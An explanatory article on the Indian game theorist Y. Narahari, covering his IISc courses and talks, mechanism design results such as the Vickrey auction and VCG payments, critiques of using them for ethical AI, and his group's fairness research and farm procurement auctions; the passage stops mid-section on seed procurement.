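# Y. Narahari's lectures and courses on fairness, ethics and socially beneficial AI

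## Who is Y. Narahari, and what has he taught and said in public about AI?

Yadati Narahari is an Indian computer scientist and game theorist at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), a research university in Bengaluru. He leads its Game Theory Lab and wrote *Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), a textbook for engineers. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Mechanism design uses the same mathematics to find rules under which self-interested people will bring about a result that somebody wants. Narahari has worked on auctions, online markets and social networks, and in recent years mostly on Indian farming, where he combines game theory with machine learning. In 2021 he began a course on AI for social good.

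That background suggests that Narahari approaches ethical AI as a mechanism designer, asking both what a fair algorithm should do with its data and whether people will supply honest data once they know how the algorithm uses it. His courses and lecture notes cover the second question at length. His views on AI ethics itself are harder to establish, because little more than a title survives for most of his public talks.

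### From factories to farms

According to his home page, Narahari came to IISc in August 1979 as an engineering student, took three degrees there, and joined the faculty of the Department of Computer Science and Automation in February 1988. He remained on the faculty until 31 July 2024 and is now an honorary professor. He chaired the department from 2009 to 2014 and was then dean of the division of electrical, electronics and computer sciences until 2021. Twenty-nine students have completed PhDs with him.

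His subjects changed a good deal over those years, and *Invited Talks in India*, the lecture list on his IISc website, is a fair record of the changes. In 1986 he was speaking about flexible manufacturing systems. Internet auctions appear in 1999 and social networks about ten years later. In November 2015 he gave a talk at IBM Research Day on "melding" mechanism design with machine learning, and about two-thirds of the talks he lists since the start of 2022 are on agriculture. AI came late in this sequence, and judging by the titles, he seems to have taken it up as a new way to apply what he already knew about auctions and incentives.

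### Agents, rules and welfare

Narahari uses three terms throughout his teaching. The first is *strategic agent*, a person or organisation that acts, and may misreport, to get the result it prefers. In the textbook's first chapter, online as *Introduction and Overview* (2021), he describes such agents as rational, meaning that they pick the strategy that maximises their own payoff, and intelligent, meaning that they can work out which strategy that is. He points out that computer scientists ordinarily assume the machines running an algorithm will follow it faithfully. But when self-interested people provide the inputs, they may give false ones, and even a correct algorithm can fail.

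*Mechanism design* is the choice of rules for such people. Narahari's favourite example is a mother who wants her two children to share a cake equally. In *The Mechanism Design Environment*, a set of lecture notes, Narahari (2012) has the mother tell one child to cut the cake in two and the other to choose a piece. If the first child cuts it into shares of x and 1 − x, the second takes the larger share. The first keeps the smaller, which is largest when x is one half. A greedy child who thinks ahead therefore cuts evenly, and the mother does not need to measure the cake or appeal to anyone's sense of justice. Narahari (2011) had already shown the example on a slide in *Analytics with Strategic Users*, a talk to an Indo-US workshop in Bangalore, and he used it again in 2019.

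This neat example assumes that both children want more cake and do not care which part. If one loves icing and the other does not, the cutter will make two pieces that she values equally, but the chooser may get a piece he thinks is worth far more than half. Neither child would envy the other, but the mother would not quite get the equal division she wanted. Narahari remarks that it would be interesting to see what rule would suit more than two children, but does not discuss it further.

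The remaining term, *social welfare*, means the total value that all the agents get from an outcome. The cake example doesn't illustrate it, because the mother's rule is about dividing the cake fairly, and social welfare doesn't depend on how the total is divided. This distinction matters for any discussion of ethics. If a gram of cake is worth the same to both children, an even split and a ninety-ten split produce the same social welfare.

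A better example for welfare, from the same chapter, is the Braess paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. Drivers travel from S to T through either A or B. The roads from S to A and from B to T are narrow, and each takes m/50 minutes when m vehicles use it. The roads from S to B and from A to T take 25 minutes regardless of traffic. With 1,000 vehicles, 500 take each route, and every journey takes 10 + 25 = 35 minutes. Suppose a link with zero travel time is then added from A to B. The narrow road from S to A takes at most 20 minutes, less than the 25-minute road to B, so every driver takes it. By the same reasoning, every driver then crosses to B and takes the narrow road to T. Each journey now takes 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes, 5 minutes longer than before the link was added. No driver can gain by changing route alone, since either of the old routes would now take 45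 minutes. Narahari adds that congestion in Seoul fell sharply after the city closed a fast arterial road during the restoration of the Cheonggyecheon stream.

He applies the same idea to matching markets, which assign students to colleges, new doctors to hospitals or kidneys to patients. Perhaps the nearest thing to a moral claim in the chapter is his statement that well-designed rules in these markets lead to "maximization of social welfare" and that faster matching of organs has saved lives.

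### The course on AI for social good

Narahari introduced E0 388, Topics in Artificial Intelligence for Social Good, in August 2021, according to his IISc news page. The syllabus is in IISc's course catalogue, *Scheme of Instruction* (2021). The course was practical, with two hours of lectures and two three-hour laboratory sessions a week.

The syllabus starts with the stages of a project: defining the problem, learning about the field, collecting and cleaning the data, finding an algorithm, building a proof of concept and deploying it. It then covers a "toolkit" drawn from data science, optimisation, machine learning and game theory, and lists "Scalability, Explainability, Fairness, Ethics" as "Key Requirements". The rest is case studies in healthcare, education, wildlife conservation, transport, climate modelling, the delivery of justice and fair division (the mathematics of sharing things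 out), with more detail on agriculture and pandemics. The agriculture topics include crop price prediction, cooperative farming and "markets for social welfare maximisation", and the pandemic topics include lockdowns, testing strategies and vaccination planning. Both also include incentive design.

The syllabus listed fairness and ethics by name, but the entry doesn't include how much time they got or what Narahari said about them, and it gives the readings only as "Current Literature". Their place next to scalability suggests that he treated them as engineering requirements for a finished system, though four words are weak evidence. Students needed at least two prerequisite courses from a set. The eight that the entry names in full are all technical, covering machine learning, pattern recognition, reinforcement learning, optimisation, data analytics and game theory. Students did not need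 any background in philosophy, law or social science.

It is not clear how often the course ran. Narahari still describes it near the top of his home page as one of the two courses he teaches, but further down he lists it among those he has "earlier offered". An index of course outcomes in IISc's *Programme outcomes* includes his game theory course but not E0 388, though the index may just be incomplete.

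### The game theory course

E1 254, Game Theory, is the older and steadier of the two courses. Narahari's home page lists him as teaching it with Siddharth Barman, a colleague in the same field, from January to April 2026. IISc's *Game Theory* (2017) describes the course as he taught it alone, in three parts: non-cooperative games, in which each player acts alone; mechanism design; and cooperative games, in which players form groups and divide what the group earns. He expected students to finish the course able to design "correct and robust solutions" that work for rational and intelligent agents. The syllabus has no unit on ethics and none called fairness.

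Fairness does come up in the cooperative part, which includes the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a joint gain. The textbook's first chapter introduces it with an example in which three people have a sum of 300 to share, and any two who agree can impose a division. Players 1 and 2 first agree to take 150 each, leaving player 3 with nothing. Player 3 then offers player 2 a split of 225 for player 2 and 75 for himself. Player 1, now left with nothing, offers player 3 a split of 200 for himself and 100 for player 3, which is better for both. The offers can go on forever because no division is stable. In any division, some pair holds no more than 200 between them and could take the whole 300 by combining.

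The Shapley value settles the division another way. Each person receives the average of what he adds when the three arrive one at a time, taken over every possible order. The first to arrive adds nothing, the second completes a majority and adds 300, and the third adds nothing. Each person comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each receives 300 × 2/6 = 100. Narahari calls the result "a fair way of allocating the wealth". Fair here means precisely that reward is in proportion to average contribution, which a student can calculate. Whether contribution is the right basis for sharing is a question for moral philosophy, and the formula assumes that it is.

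The textbook is also used outside IISc. For example, IIT Hyderabad's *Course Details* lists it as a reference for an elective that covers voting, matching and cake division. There is no sign of a full online course by Narahari. Swaprava Nath of IIT Bombay teaches the course with the most likely title, *Introduction to Game Theory and Mechanism Design*, on NPTEL, India's platform of free university courses.

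### The public talks

His own list of talks in India runs from 1986 to April 2026. The table lists the talks most closely related to AI, incentives and social benefit.

| Date | Title | Audience | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2011 | Analytics with Strategic Users | Indo-US workshop, Bangalore | Some slides |
| 26 July 2014 | How to realize social goals in a … society consisting of self-interested agents? | IISc Alumni Association | Title in his list |
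| 17 November 2017 | Mechanism Design for Modern AI Applications | ACM COMPUTE conference, Bhopal | Title in his list |
| 17 March 2018 | Why Mechanism Design is Required for Machine Learning | IIT Bombay | Title in his list |
| 11 January 2019 | Why Mechanism Design is Needed for Machine Learning | Anna University, Chennai | Title in his list |
| 23 May 2019 | Mechanism Design | Course on complex systems at ICTS, a theoretical science institute | Slides |
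| 20 January 2021 | Game Theory and Mechanism Design for Social Good | Board for IT Education Standards, Bangalore | Title in his list |
| 7 February 2022 | AIML, Social Good, and Agriculture | Workshop on AI for social good, CSIR-CSIO and IIT Ropar | Title in his list |
| 5 March 2025 | Algorithms for Modern Agriculture with Artificial Intelligence and Game Theory | ACM India annual event, Coimbatore | Video |
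| 6 December 2025 | Cooperative Game Theory Meets Explainable Artificial Intelligence | Workshop at IISc | Title in his list |
| 3 March 2026 | AI and Game Theory Meet Indian Agriculture to Empower Farmers | Vidyashilp University, Bangalore | Title in his list |

Narahari is most likely to have set out a general view in his two lectures on why machine learning needs mechanism design and his 2021 lecture on social good, but no slides, abstract or recording of them has been found. The best substitute is his 2019 ICTS lecture, *Mechanism Design*, which asked how to "realize social goals in the presence of self-interested agents" (Narahari, 2019). That phrase is nearly the title of his alumni lecture five years earlier.

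No title in the list contains the words ethics, fairness, bias or responsible AI. Three talks from 2018 have "trustworthy" in their titles, but they are about market platforms built on blockchains. He also spoke to the Agastya Foundation about AI tools in education in January 2024, the same month that a committee he chaired reported to IISc on the subject. He gave a similar talk at the company Ellucian. His list dates it to December 2025 but places it among the entries for late 2024, so the year is probably a mistake.

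At an AI day that IISc (2019) organised, Narahari gave a ten-minute introduction to the institute's new master's degree in AI. Barman's talk that day, "Fairness vs Efficiency", is easy to credit to Narahari by mistake.

Titles are a poor guide to what a talk covers, and the list leaves out his talks abroad, which he lists separately. In July 2024 his students and former students held a three-day meeting, IISc's *Game Theory, Mechanism Design, and Artificial Intelligence Symposium* (2024). He was one of the speakers, and the organisers put recordings of selected talks online. His lab opened a YouTube channel that September. He may well have discussed responsible AI in one of these talks or videos under a different title.

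Fairness has been a regular subject of his group's research, though he has seldom put the word in the title of a lecture. The summaries in IISc's *Research Snippets* include "Achieving Fairness as well as Stability in Matchings" and "How do we make stochastic bandits fair?" A bandit is an algorithm that learns by trial which of several options gives the highest reward.

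## How does he teach that rules can be designed to serve social goals?

Narahari explained the method in a lecture on 23 May 2019 at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences (ICTS) in Bengaluru. The lecture was scheduled for an hour and a half in a course on complex systems, the day after his co-author Dinesh Garg introduced non-cooperative games (ICTS, 2019). Narahari began with markets that computer scientists already work on, such as search engines' auctions of advertising space, companies' purchasing auctions, and matching markets for students, doctors and farmers. He wrote in the slides that many such problems involve "strategic agents which can derail the algorithms and solutions in different ways". He repeated his familiar question of how to reach social goals among self-interested agents, and also asked how to make those agents behave honestly. In his view, game theory and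 mechanism design have "principled answers".

### Getting the truth and using it

In the lecture, Narahari separates two problems. The *elicitation problem* is how to get each agent to reveal what only that agent knows. The *aggregation problem* is which outcome to choose once the agents have reported. His lecture notes illustrate both with a planner who wants the shortest path across a network. Each link is owned by a different agent, and only that agent knows the cost of using it. Computing the shortest path from a list of costs is routine, but an owner may have reasons to report a false cost.

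He also tells a folk tale about elicitation, which Indians attribute to the court advisers Birbal and Tenali Rama and others to King Solomon. Two women claim the same baby. The adviser proposes cutting it in half, the real mother begs him not to, and the king gives her the child. Narahari's slides label both women "Rational and Intelligent", but an intelligent impostor would see through the proposal and beg as well. The trick therefore fails if the impostor thinks ahead, whereas the cake rule, under which one child cuts and the other chooses, works on children who think ahead.

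The formal version needs some notation. There are n agents and a set X of possible outcomes. Agent i's private information is θᵢ, the agent's *type*, which comes from a set Θᵢ of possible types. A *social choice function* picks one outcome for every combination of types:

f : Θ₁ × … × Θₙ → X

Write uᵢ(x, θᵢ) for what outcome x is worth to agent i when the agent's true type is θᵢ, and θ₋ᵢ for the reports of everybody else. The function f is truthful if, for every agent i, every true type θᵢ, every false report θ′ᵢ and every θ₋ᵢ,

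uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ).

The left side is what the agent gets by being honest and the right side is what the agent gets by lying, both valued at the true type. This condition, called dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, is demanding because honesty has to be best whatever the others report. Narahari also teaches a weaker condition, Bayesian incentive compatibility, under which honesty is best on average as long as everyone else is honest too.

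Neither definition requires f to be a good rule. For example, a function that always picks agent 1's favourite outcome is a truthful social choice function.

### The second-price auction

Narahari's worked example is an auction that the economist William Vickrey described in 1961. Four bidders want one item, which is worth 40, 50, 60 and 80 to them respectively. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the highest losing bid. If everyone bids honestly, the fourth bidder wins, pays 60 and gains 80 − 60 = 20. The others neither pay nor gain anything.

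Narahari goes straight from these numbers to a general proof, but it helps to try some false bids first. Suppose the fourth bidder bids 55, hoping to pay less. The third bidder's 60 now wins, and the fourth bidder's gain falls from 20 to 0. A bid of 65 would have changed nothing, since the fourth bidder would still have won and paid 60. If the third bidder, who values the item at 60, instead bids 90 to be sure of getting it, he wins, pays 80 and loses 20. As Garg, Narahari and Gujar explain in their tutorial *Foundations of Mechanism Design*, a bidder's own bid determines whether he wins but not how much he then pays.

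For the proof, let V be what the item is worth to one bidder and B the highest bid from anyone else.

- **V is at least B.** Any bid of B or more wins and brings a gain of V − B, which is zero or positive. Any lower bid loses and brings 0. An honest bid of V wins, so the bidder gets the better result.
- **V is less than B.** Winning now takes a bid of at least B and brings V − B, which is a loss. Any lower bid brings 0. An honest bid of V loses, so again the bidder gets the better result.

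Bidding honestly is therefore never worse than lying, and the bidder does not need to know or guess B. The auction is also allocatively efficient, because the item goes to the person who values it most. It is individually rational, because losers pay nothing and an honest winner never pays more than the item is worth to him.

The proof covers only bidders who lie on their own. If the third and fourth bidders colluded, the third could bid nothing, the price would drop to 50, and the two could share the 10 they saved.

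### What no rule can do

Selling a single item for money is an easy case. Narahari spent much of the rest of the lecture listing theorems about which good properties a rule can have at the same time. The slides shorten the theorems' conditions to phrases such as "when the preference structure is rich", but his 2012 lecture notes give them in full.

*The Gibbard Satterthwaite Theorem and Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Narahari, 2012) presents a discouraging result about decisions without payments, such as elections. If there are at least three outcomes but finitely many, each agent may rank them in any strict order, and f can choose any of them, then f is truthful if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular agent always gets his favourite. Voters face this problem when they abandon a candidate who has no hope of winning and vote for the lesser evil.

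If any of the conditions fails, a truthful rule without a dictator may exist. With only two outcomes, for example, nobody gains by lying in a majority vote. In Narahari's example, two agents choose among suppliers x, y and z. Agent 1 values them at 100, 50 and 0, and everybody knows this. Agent 2 is either type a, with values of 0, 50 and 100, or type b, with values of 30, 60 and 20. If the rule picks y for type a and x for type b, type b gains by lying, because it gets 30 by being honest and 60 by posing as type a. If the rule picks z for type a and x for type b, both types do better by telling the truth, because type a gets 100 instead of 0 and type b gets 30 instead of 20. Neither agent is a dictator under this rule. Of the nine possible rules, two are truthful, non-dictatorial and efficient, in the sense that no other outcome would suit both agents better. They exist because agent 1 has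 only one possible ranking and agent 2 has only two.

Money offers a more useful way out. In what economists call a *quasilinear* setting, an agent's utility is the value of the outcome plus whatever money the agent receives, so an extra rupee is worth the same to everyone. Narahari (2012), in *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, proves Groves's theorem for this setting. The planner picks the outcome k* with the highest total reported value and makes agent i a payment of

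tᵢ = (the sum of vⱼ(k*, θⱼ) over all j ≠ i) + hᵢ(θ₋ᵢ).

Here vⱼ is the value that agent j reports for the outcome, and hᵢ is any amount that does not depend on agent i's own report. Agent i's own value plus the payment equals everyone's total value plus an amount that agent i cannot change. Agent i therefore wants the highest total, as the planner does, and a lie cannot lead the planner to a higher one.

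The best-known choice of hᵢ, due to the economist Edward Clarke, makes each agent pay for the loss that his presence causes the others. In the ICTS auction, the third bidder would have won an item worth 60 if the fourth had not bid, so the fourth pays 60. This rule can go badly wrong when there is more than one item. In another of Narahari's examples, one buyer will pay 10 for two items together, a second will pay 10 for item A alone, and a third will pay 10 for item B alone. The second and third buyers win and pay nothing, because if either were absent, the others would still get a total value of 10, the same as they get with both present. The seller therefore gives away goods worth 20. Narahari adds that the second and third buyers might be false names for one person, a trick that is much easier online than in an auction room.

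The payments also don't usually balance, so some money has to leave the group or come in from outside. Green and Laffont proved that if agents may have any valuations at all, no rule can be truthful, allocatively efficient and budget balanced at once. Narahari's notes give an exception for groups with at least one member whose preferences are already known, such as a seller who has no use for the item. That member can receive any surplus or cover any deficit.

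A planner can also return most of the surplus. Garg and colleagues describe a scheme by the economist Hervé Moulin that pays each agent a rebate calculated only from the other agents' values. With one item and n agents, the share of the value created that is lost is at most (n − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1), which is two-thirds for three agents but under 2 per cent for ten. Garg and colleagues note that the rebates can make agents who wanted the item envy one who did not. If the item is worth 1 to two agents and 0 to a third, one of the first two wins it and pays 1, the other gets nothing, and the third receives a third of a unit in cash.

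If the planner settles for Bayesian incentive compatibility, the budget can balance exactly. Narahari (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanisms*, gives a payment scheme that does this and is also allocatively efficient, provided that the agents' types are statistically independent. But some people may then prefer not to take part, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that other schemes can't always avoid this problem. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller, both risk-neutral, whose values are drawn independently from overlapping ranges in which every value is possible, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. No rule, even one that is only Bayesian incentive compatible, can then bring about every worthwhile trade, balance the budget and leave each side expecting no loss. The seller gains by overstating her value and the buyer by understating his, and the payments needed to make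 both honest exceed what the trade brings in.

On his ICTS slide, Narahari states the result for quasilinear settings in general. This is too broad, because his own auction has all the properties in question if the seller takes the money and everyone knows the item is worth nothing to the seller.

These theorems are the part of the lecture with the most to offer ethics. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, applies Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem to negotiations over energy improvements to buildings. It argues that the honest question there is "which property to relax, and at what price". Under the theorem, a government must subsidise the deal, compel people to take part or accept that some good deals will fail. Choosing among these options is a moral and political question.

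### From honest reports to ethical AI

Narahari does not mention ethics, bias or AI in the slides, so readers have to connect the lecture to ethical AI themselves. The argument would probably be that AI systems increasingly make or guide collective decisions and depend on information from people with a stake in the result, so their designers should choose rules under which those people do best by being honest, and should set the system to maximise social welfare.

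Honest reporting does not stop a model from discriminating. Suppose a bank trains a model on decades of decisions by loan officers who turned down women with good incomes. Even if the records are accurate and every applicant told the truth, the model will learn to turn such women down. Although Abebe and Goldner are leading advocates of using mechanism design for social purposes, they make the same point about hiring in *Mechanism Design for Social Good* (2018). In Narahari's terms, the bank has solved the elicitation problem but chosen a bad social choice function, f.

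A defender of mechanism design can reply that the bank is free to choose a better f, for instance by adding a fairness constraint. Incentives also help produce the biased data. Abebe and Goldner describe research on how employers' hiring policies affect workers' decisions to go to college. If members of a group expect rejection whatever they do, fewer of them will pay for a degree, and the next round of data will seem to justify rejecting them. Abebe and Goldner also cite work on applicants who pay to improve their records by unfair means, which could undermine even a carefully corrected model. This is a good reply, but it makes mechanism design only one of the tools that ethical AI needs, and the ICTS lecture gives the bank no way to learn that its old records were unjust.

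Maximising social welfare is open to a different objection, because Narahari's auction measures welfare by what people will pay. Suppose the item is a course of medicine. The fourth bidder is rich and slightly ill, while the third is poor and dying and has only 60 to spend. The rich bidder wins. The auction is truthful and allocatively efficient, and it maximises social welfare as the theory measures it. The problem is the quasilinear assumption, which gives a rupee the same weight whether it comes from a rich person or a poor one.

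Within the theory, a planner who knows that the third bidder is poor could multiply his bid by 1.5. His 60 then counts as 90 and beats 80. He pays the lowest bid that would still have won, 80/1.5 or about 53, and bidding honestly remains everyone's best choice. (This calculation is not from Narahari's lecture.) But the planner has to choose the weight, which is a moral judgement, and has to know who is poor. If the planner relies on bidders to report this themselves, they could lie about it.

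Another response is to do without money, which removes the advantage of the rich. Abebe and Goldner discuss a lottery for public housing in which applicants choose homes in random order. It is truthful, since nobody gains by passing over the home they like best among those left. But it fails a fairness standard that the economists Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed in 1979, and the mechanism they designed to meet that standard is not truthful, so the designer must again choose between truthfulness and fairness.

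Abebe and Goldner think such problems are worth working on. They have helped to run a research group on mechanism design for social good since 2016. Their examples include Kudu, a Ugandan text-message service through which farmers and city buyers post their prices and find each other. They write that designers must work with people who know the field and with the communities affected to set objectives correctly.

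Several critics doubt that this is enough. *The normative gap* (Hitzig, 2019) examines how economists redesigned the algorithm that assigns children to Boston's public schools. Hitzig argues that the economists' objectives came to differ from the policymakers' goals, and that a technical design can make it harder for the people affected to object on moral grounds. Parents, for example, will find it harder to dispute a proof than a school board's view of what is fair. This seems the most serious criticism for ethical AI, because it applies even when a mechanism works as intended.

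In *Design choices* (2021), Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan examine who designs mechanisms, and observe that mechanism design now structures online advertising markets and other platform businesses. Narahari's slides include a search-advertising auction meant to maximise "social utility", but also list Myerson's optimal mechanisms, which economists developed to maximise a seller's revenue. The same mathematics can serve either purpose, and in a commercial market the platform usually chooses between them.

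In *Working towards a dialectical understanding of the political ideology within technological projects*, Reiber (2026) takes Abebe and Goldner's programme as a case study and objects that it assumes people compete when they might cooperate, and that it accepts existing markets, such as housing bought and sold as an asset, as fixed. The first objection also applies to Narahari's teaching, since his notes give players the "sole objective" of maximising their own payoffs. But it is weaker than it looks, because a truthful rule guards against selfish people without requiring anyone to be selfish. The objection about markets is harder to answer, because an auction takes the bidders' wealth as given, and none of the theorems in the lecture covers how they acquired it.

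Researchers other than Narahari have applied these ideas to the goals of AI systems. Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People judge a model's answers, a scoring function learns from their judgements, and the model learns to give answers that score well. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a hidden vote, because the training compresses many people's conflicting judgements into a single model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys cases in which such methods provably violate conditions that a reasonable way of combining preferences should meet. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies people who misreport their judgements to pull the model towards their own beliefs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that work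 finds a trade-off between giving people an incentive to be honest and getting a good final model. Even if every judge is honest, the model learns only what those judges prefer, so the developer's choice of judges matters a good deal.

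## What does fairness mean in his group's work, and how has he applied it to Indian farming?

In his lectures, Narahari leaves it to the designer to decide what is fair. In research papers, he and his students have had to be more definite, because an algorithm can meet only an explicit condition. Four of the group's PhD students defended theses with "fairness" in the title between June 2023 and May 2024, according to the news page of the Game Theory Lab, IISc. The papers differ in how they define fairness and whom they protect. All the definitions come from joint papers, so none is Narahari's view alone.

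### A minimum share for every option

Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019) begin *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* with the US housing department's lawsuit against Facebook for letting advertisers target housing advertisements by gender, race and religion. An algorithm can produce the same result without anyone intending it. If it learns that men click on an advertisement more often than women, it will show the advertisement mostly to men.

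Their remedy is to guarantee each option i (here, a group of viewers) a fixed fraction rᵢ of all selections. If Nᵢ,ₜ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen option i in t rounds, then after every round

⌊rᵢt⌋ − Nᵢ,ₜ ≤ α.

The brackets mean rounding down, and α is the shortfall that the designer will tolerate. If women's share is 0.4 and α is zero, women must have seen the advertisement at least 40 times after 100 displays and 400 times after 1,000. An earlier algorithm by Li and colleagues guaranteed the shares only in the long run, so a group could receive less than its share for some time first.

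Before each choice, the algorithm checks whether any option has fallen behind its guarantee by more than the tolerance. If so, it picks the option furthest behind. If not, it lets an ordinary learning algorithm choose. The guarantee holds whichever learning algorithm the designer uses.

To meet the guarantee, the algorithm gives up some reward, which researchers call *regret*. Suppose 5 in 100 men click and 4 in 100 women do. Showing all 1,000 advertisements to men brings 50 clicks on average, while reserving 400 for women brings 30 + 16 = 46. The loss of four clicks is the share reserved for women (0.4) times the number of advertisements (1,000) times the gap in reward (0.01). This loss grows as long as the algorithm runs, so Patil and colleagues also compare the algorithm with the best policy that respects the same guarantees. By that measure, the regret of their main version stays below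 a fixed limit over a long run, about 4.3 times the sum of the gaps between the best option and the others.

In one of their simulations, the best of ten options gave an average reward of 0.8, and the others gave between 0.02 and 0.10 less. Each option was guaranteed 5 per cent of the million rounds. With no tolerance for shortfalls, those settings imply a loss of 27,000 out of a possible 800,000, or a little over 3 per cent. A large enough tolerance sharply reduced the regret, but only by letting the algorithm leave options well short of their shares.

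The algorithm takes the shares as given, so it does not settle the hard ethical question of what they should be. Patil and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that fair rules are those people would accept without knowing their own place in society. That may justify having a guarantee, but it does not determine how large the guarantee should be. They also keep every guarantee below an equal share because they argue that promising any option more would be unfair, so a group that is larger or needier than the rest cannot be guaranteed a bigger share. The guarantee covers only seeing the advertisement for a home, not getting the home.

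### The worst-off voter

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Sreedurga, Bhardwaj and Narahari (2022), in *Maxmin Participatory Budgeting*, study a rule that protects whoever does worst. Each voter approves a set of projects, and a voter's benefit is the money spent on the projects that he or she approves. Among all the sets S that the budget can cover, the rule picks one that achieves

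max over S of (min over i of uᵢ(S)),

where uᵢ(S) is voter i's benefit.

Suppose there are three voters and a budget of 6. Project A costs 6 and project B costs 3, and voters 1 and 2 approve both. Project C costs 3, and only voter 3 approves it. Funding A gives the voters 6, 6 and 0, a total of 12. Funding B and C gives them 3, 3 and 3, a total of 9. A rule that maximises the total picks A, while maxmin picks B and C, which leaves voters 1 and 2 with 3 less each and voter 3 with 3 more.

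Sreedurga and colleagues give a similar example with three villages of 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000 people and $50 million for schools. Maximising the total means spending everything on the largest village. An egalitarian choice gives that village $30 million, the middle one $14 million and the smallest $6 million, which is all the smallest asked for.

The rule ignores how many voters hold each view. If two million people held the views of voters 1 and 2, it would still choose B and C. This protects minorities, but it also lets one voter with unusual views change the result for everyone. Sreedurga and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that real voters usually fall into a few groups. In a 2018 vote in Powązki, Warsaw, for example, 3,482 voters cast only 16 different ballots.

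A more troublesome feature of the rule is that it measures a project's benefit by its cost, so a cheap project counts as a small benefit. Suppose the budget is 6 and there are two voters. Both approve a project costing 1, and each also approves a different project costing 3. The rule funds the two expensive projects and drops the one both voters wanted. Sreedurga and colleagues also prove that a winning project can lose because its price has fallen, so a village that finds a cheaper builder for its school could lose funding for it.

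The rule also gives no weight to gains above the minimum. In the village example, building one $10 million school in each of the three villages would tie with the egalitarian choice while leaving $20 million unspent. Officials could spend the remainder, since adding another affordable project never makes a winning set lose, but the rule doesn't determine who should benefit. The authors suggest studying leximin, which breaks such ties by helping the next worst-off person, and so on.

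Finding the best set is computationally hard in general. The paper's shortcut first allows fractions of projects, which makes the problem easy, and then funds whole projects in order of how much money the fractional solution gives each one. It found an optimal solution on every real data set tested.

Getting voters to report honestly is harder. If a truthful rule always spends as much of the budget as it can, it cannot guarantee more than two-thirds of the best possible minimum. Suppose eight projects cost 1 each and the budget is 4. Voter 1 approves projects 1 to 4, voter 2 approves 5 to 8, and the rule funds 1, 2, 5 and 6. Now suppose voter 2 really likes 1, 2, 5 and 6. A truthful rule must still fund exactly those four, or voter 2 could get them by pretending to approve 5 to 8. Voter 1 then gets only two approved projects, although funding 1, 2, 3 and 5 would have given each voter three.

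### Farming as AI for social good

In his talks, Narahari's main example of AI for social good is farming. About 85 per cent of Indian farmers hold less than five acres, according to *Technologies for Transformation of Indian Agriculture* (2022), the Indian National Academy of Engineering's report on a workshop it held that January. Narahari gave the keynote on AI and proposed three national "grand challenges": recommending crops, predicting yields and prices, and giving farmers easy access to markets. He also warned that AI in farming was at the peak of a hype cycle and would end in disillusionment unless researchers quickly solved its main problems.

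He made his most direct known statement on AI ethics in the same keynote. According to the report, he suggested a governance framework based on "FATE (Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, Ethics)" and called for guidelines on data standards, privacy and security. This is someone else's one-sentence summary, and it doesn't explain what the framework would require or who would enforce it. The report also includes a call for responsible algorithms, but Aadith Moorthy, the head of the company Boomitra, made that point in a later panel.

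Another panellist, Trilochan Shastry, who founded an organisation that works with farmer cooperatives, doubted that farmers needed much AI. He thought water, credit and access to markets mattered more, and pointed to the success of the dairy cooperative Amul. He said people with solutions should "get out of the way and let the farmers solve ...".

Narahari's own programme is called GRAMA, which stands for game theory, random processes, AI and machine learning for agriculture and also means "village" in several Indian languages. In *Algorithmic Agriculture and the GRAMA project*, the abstract of a talk at IISc, Narahari (2024) lists five problems: predicting crop prices, recommending crops, planning how much of each to grow, buying inputs and selling produce. India's rural development bank, NABARD, and the state-owned company Bharat Electronics fund the work. Narahari says the talk will convey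 the "excitement and challenge in designing creative algorithms" for "social good applications such as agriculture". Social good seems to mean a field of application here, and the abstract does not discuss which farmers might gain or lose.

He has since presented the subject to wider audiences, including the computing society ACM India in March 2025. On 26 September 2025, four government educational television channels broadcast a schools programme about his research, announced in IISc's *Impactful research on "Empowering India's Farmers with AI" by Prof. Narahari* (2025). The announcements of both give little more than titles. "Empowering" is also in the title of the NABARD project that his group won in October 2021. The word may describe his aims better than "ethics" does, since several of the group's tools are meant to raise farmers' incomes.

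IISc's *Roundtable on Transformational Technologies for Agriculture in India* (2023) lists Narahari in a discussion group at a March 2023 meeting. The group considered how to reward farmers for accurate information and discourage false reports. One proposal was an encrypted database whose users would pay a tiny amount to run their programs on it, while contributors would earn more for better data. Someone objected to relying on samples instead, because this would leave out farmers who did not fit the general pattern. The notes do not name the speakers, so none of this can be credited to Narahari.

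### How a collective buys seed

The group's most developed farming work is on auctions for seeds, fertiliser and pesticide, which take about half of a small farmer's costs. Many farmers buy these on credit from intermediaries, who can then also control the sale of the crop. A farmer collective, which buys for hundreds of farmers at once, can bargain for a lower price and check quality. Bhardwaj, Fatima and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Efficient Procurement of Agricultural Inputs for Farmers*, and a follow-up a year later propose the following procedure:

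1. Farmers tell the collective, perhaps through a mobile app, which varieties they need and how much.
2. The collective adds up the orders for each variety.
3. It finds suppliers and rejects those with a poor reputation or poor quality.
4. Each remaining supplier submits a list of prices that fall with quantity. For example, the first 500 packets might cost $20 each, the next 1,000 $18 and the next 1,000 $16. An order for 1,800 would then cost 500 × 20 + 1,000 × 18 + 300 × 16 = $32,800.
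5. A rule decides how much each supplier sells and what it receives.
6. The collective sells the goods to its members at an affordable price.

The 2022 version uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule for step 5. With a single lot, this is a reverse second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. If three suppliers bid $13, $14 and $15, the first wins and receives $14.

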